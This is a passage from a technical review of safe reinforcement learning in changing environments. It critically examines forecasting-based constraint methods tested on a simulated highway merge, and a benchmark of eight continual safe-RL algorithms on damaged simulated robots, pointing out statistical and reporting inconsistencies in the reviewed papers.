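| Method | Response to change | Required knowledge or assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Forecasts performance | Performance changes smoothly | Soft |
| CASRL | Infers the context | Safe states and safe actions | Soft |
| Meta-SRL | Adjusts the starting policy for each task | Smooth policies and value functions | Soft |
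| Carr and colleagues' shield | Tracks the possible states | States to reach and states to avoid | Hard |
| Masked FTLPP | Predicts the next task | Unsafe states for each task | Hard |

A "hard" guarantee here limits the probability of a violation in each state, which is stricter than limiting expected cost per episode. Tomashevskiy concludes that all the methods except masked FTLPP and Carr and colleagues' shield offer only soft guarantees, which allow some violation. This conclusion is not entirely consistent with the survey's claim that methods that stay in familiar regions satisfy hard constraints, provided the change leaves those regions untouched.

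Both exceptions require knowledge of which states are dangerous. CASRL does too, and the survey mentions that PEARL+ assumes a known set of safe states. These methods allow the environment to change, but they rely on the other assumption even more heavily than a learner with a safe baseline does, because a list of unsafe states has to be correct for conditions the agent has not yet met, while the baseline only has to be safe under current conditions.

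### Tightening constraints before a predicted change

The survey calls for methods that forecast safe states, adapt hard constraints to the context and treat the speed of adjustment as part of safety. Three papers from 2026 propose such methods, and they appear to share the survey's author. Timofey Tomashevskiy of McMaster University wrote the survey (January) and the first paper (May). The second (July) is by Timothy Tomashevskiy of the same department, and the third (September) is by Tim Tomashevskiy, with the same university email address as Timofey. The papers are therefore not independent support for the survey's conclusions or for one another. All three also use the same driving simulator, and their main tests use the same task, merging a car onto a highway.

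The May proposal, LILAC+, describes the context by traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the amount of sensor noise. It counts how often one context has followed another and uses these counts to predict the next contexts. Tomashevskiy then combines three constraints:

- The first adjusts limits such as the minimum gap between cars to the current and predicted context.
- The second compares how fast the context is likely to change with the fastest change from which the safety layer has recently recovered. If the predicted change is faster, the limits become stricter.
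- The third divides the remaining safety budget among the remaining steps. With a budget of 2 and 100 steps left, the car may incur a cost of 0.02 per step. High predicted risk and fast change can reduce this allowance, for example to a third.

An action has to satisfy all three constraints. Otherwise, the safety layer replaces it or uses a cautious fallback. The averages over 30 runs in strongly changing traffic were:

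| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints alone removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed about two thirds of the rest and earned 8% less reward than the fixed constraints. A stricter fixed constraint might have had a similar effect, but the main comparison includes only one fixed setting.

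In the experiment, LILAC+'s detector reads the current context directly from the simulator, so the results don't show whether LILAC+ can detect change. A real car would have to estimate other drivers' aggressiveness from their behaviour. The predictor assumes the current context will continue unless recent observations suggest otherwise, so it is likely to miss the first occurrence of a new kind of change. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that wrong predictions can produce the wrong constraints, and that strict safety is impossible if no safe action or fallback exists.

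*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* replaces the simulator's context with a learned one. A neural network summarizes recent experience as a list of numbers, and a second network predicts that list ten updates ahead. The distance between the current and predicted lists is the expected change, A. The method also uses training runs to estimate C, the largest change after which violations have reliably stayed below a tolerated level.

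If A exceeds C, the method lowers the risk it accepts from each action. For example, suppose A is 0.6, C is 0.4 and the normal risk limit is 0.10. The ratio A/C exceeds 1 by 0.5. If the designers subtract 0.08 for each unit of excess, the limit falls to 0.06. A shield then blocks actions above this limit, and a penalty on reward trains the agent to avoid them. The average shares of steps with a violation, over ten random seeds, were:

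| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.90% | 8.40% | 6.98% |
| Penalty only | 5.60% | 4.15% | 5.98% |
| Shield only | 5.10% | 3.35% | 3.08% |
| Penalty and shield | 4.40% | 5.35% | 4.02% |

These figures can't show how well the agent recovers from a change, because the context switched with probability one half at every step and each 1,000-step window therefore contained about 500 switches. In the "penalty only" and "shield only" rows, the average over 1,000-step windows is higher than the worst such window, which is impossible if the figures match their definitions.

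The method logs its prediction errors, but the published results omit them, so the accuracy of its forecasts remains untested. If the context updates at every step and switches half the time, knowing the current context probably helps very little in predicting the one ten steps later. The results also omit task reward, so a car that often braked for no reason could still score well.

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* deals more directly with wrong forecasts. Its method, FC-Goal, assumes that the context stays the same within an episode. It works in four steps:

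- It infers the context from the first few movements of the episode.
- It predicts the contexts of at least ten future episodes. Around each prediction, it draws a region large enough to have contained the true context in a chosen share of past forecasts, a technique called conformal calibration.
- It makes a cautious estimate of how much room the car will have at each of the next steps.
- It simulates several driving manoeuvres and accepts only those that keep enough room under the contexts it samples from the region. If none qualifies, the car falls back on a cautious action, such as braking in its lane.

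Under the accompanying theorem, the car keeps its safety margin over the next n steps with probability at least 1 − α − nq, where α is the chance that the true context lies outside the region and q is the chance that an estimate of the available room is too high. With α = 0.05, q = 0.01 and n = 10, the probability is at least 85%. Over 1,000 steps, or 100 such ten-step periods, the bound on the chance of a failure is 100 × 0.15 = 15, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

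To bring this down to 1%, α would have to be at most 0.0001 even if the estimates of room never failed. Calibrating a region that precisely takes about 10,000 past episodes. Those episodes also have to be representative of future ones, and they probably won't be when a new kind of change occurs. The guarantee also doesn't quite match the algorithm, because the theorem uses the context of the current episode, whereas the algorithm checks the car's position k steps ahead against the context it predicts for k episodes ahead.

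In a test where the context changed after 30% of episodes, removing parts of the method gave these results:

| Version | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Current context only | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| Forecasts without calibration | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 |

Adding forecasts to the current context only reduced collisions from 2.74% to 2.03%. Most of the remaining improvement came from calibration, which accounts for forecast errors. The full method also reduced collisions by about 96% when the context never changed, so much of its benefit seems to come from checking manoeuvres in advance, regardless of the forecast.

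FC-Goal also reduced collisions on other road layouts, for example from 6.18% to 0.49% at intersections. However, the published summary may have mixed up some results. Its highway figures, 11.76% and 0.34%, are exactly the averages of the detailed merging results, but its merging row has different figures. The tests used three random seeds, so independent replication would be valuable.

### Eight methods on damaged robots

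Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, ask whether agents can adapt to a change, stay safe while doing so and remember what they learned when old conditions return. They built three simulated environments:

- Damaged HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that earns reward for speed but incurs a cost of 1 at every step above about 3.2 m/s. It loses its front or back leg and later gets it back. There are eight phases of a million steps each.
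- Damaged Ant is a four-legged robot with a limit of about 2.6 m/s. It loses both front legs or both back legs, on the same schedule.
- Safe Continual World is a robotic arm that has to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90. Each task lasts two million steps, and the sequence runs twice.

The eight algorithms include ordinary PPO and three safe methods: CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and its PID-controlled version, CPPO-PID. Two others aim to prevent forgetting. Experience replay mixes old data into new updates. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, estimates after each task how much each weight in the neural network mattered, then penalises later changes to it. The penalty for weight i is

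(k/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ is the current weight, θᵢ* its value after the earlier task, Fᵢ its estimated importance and k the strength of the penalty.

Coursey and colleagues propose two safe versions of EWC. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward. CF-EWC leaves the reward alone but reduces the importance of weights that mattered in costly situations, so the agent can change them more freely. The averages over five random seeds and all tasks were:

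| Method | Cheetah reward | Cheetah cost | Ant reward | Ant cost | Arm success | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 2,709 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 831 | 2,676 | 1,010 | 12% | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 577 | 2,689 | 801 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
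| Experience replay | 505 | 667 | – | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 2,690 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 11,209 | 79% | 126,259 |

The costs are totals per visit to a task, so they can be used to rank the methods but don't show how often each one broke a limit. Experience replay ran out of memory in the two larger environments. Its low cost for the cheetah isn't a success, because an agent that barely learns to run seldom exceeds the speed limit.

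Coursey and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop in an agent's reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, divided by the reward the agent had gained through learning. In the cheetah environment, CPO lost 59% of its gain, PPO and CPPO-PID each lost 24%, and Safe EWC lost 18%. EWC without a safety penalty also lost 24%, so EWC alone didn't help PPO remember there.

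No method adapted well and stayed safe in all three environments. Safe EWC was the best compromise for the two running robots. Its cost was clearly lower for the ant, but for the cheetah the difference was well within the variation between runs. With the arm, Safe EWC completed only 14% of tasks, while CPO completed 85% at nearly three times the cost. The standard deviation of the arm's costs was above the average for six of the seven methods, so small differences there mean little.

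CF-EWC was about as unsafe as PPO. Letting the agent change the weights behind costly behaviour did not stop it from behaving that way again. Coursey and colleagues suggest that future methods should deliberately preserve what the agent has learned about safety.

Another variant of Safe EWC adds the cost penalty to the training objective instead of subtracting it from the reward. Its published results are identical to those of PPO with EWC, down to the last digit. One would expect this if the measured cost entered the objective as a constant, because a constant does not change the gradient.

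In the experiment, the agents knew when each task changed, which real agents often don't. The EWC methods use this information to decide when to save the important weights. Even so, the training curves of CPO and both EWC methods show more violations at the start of new tasks, although the safety rule stayed the same.

CPO's costs with the arm jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but rarely completed the tasks. Detecting a change sooner would therefore solve only part of the problem, because a robot that detects the loss of a leg still has to learn how its old movements work without it.
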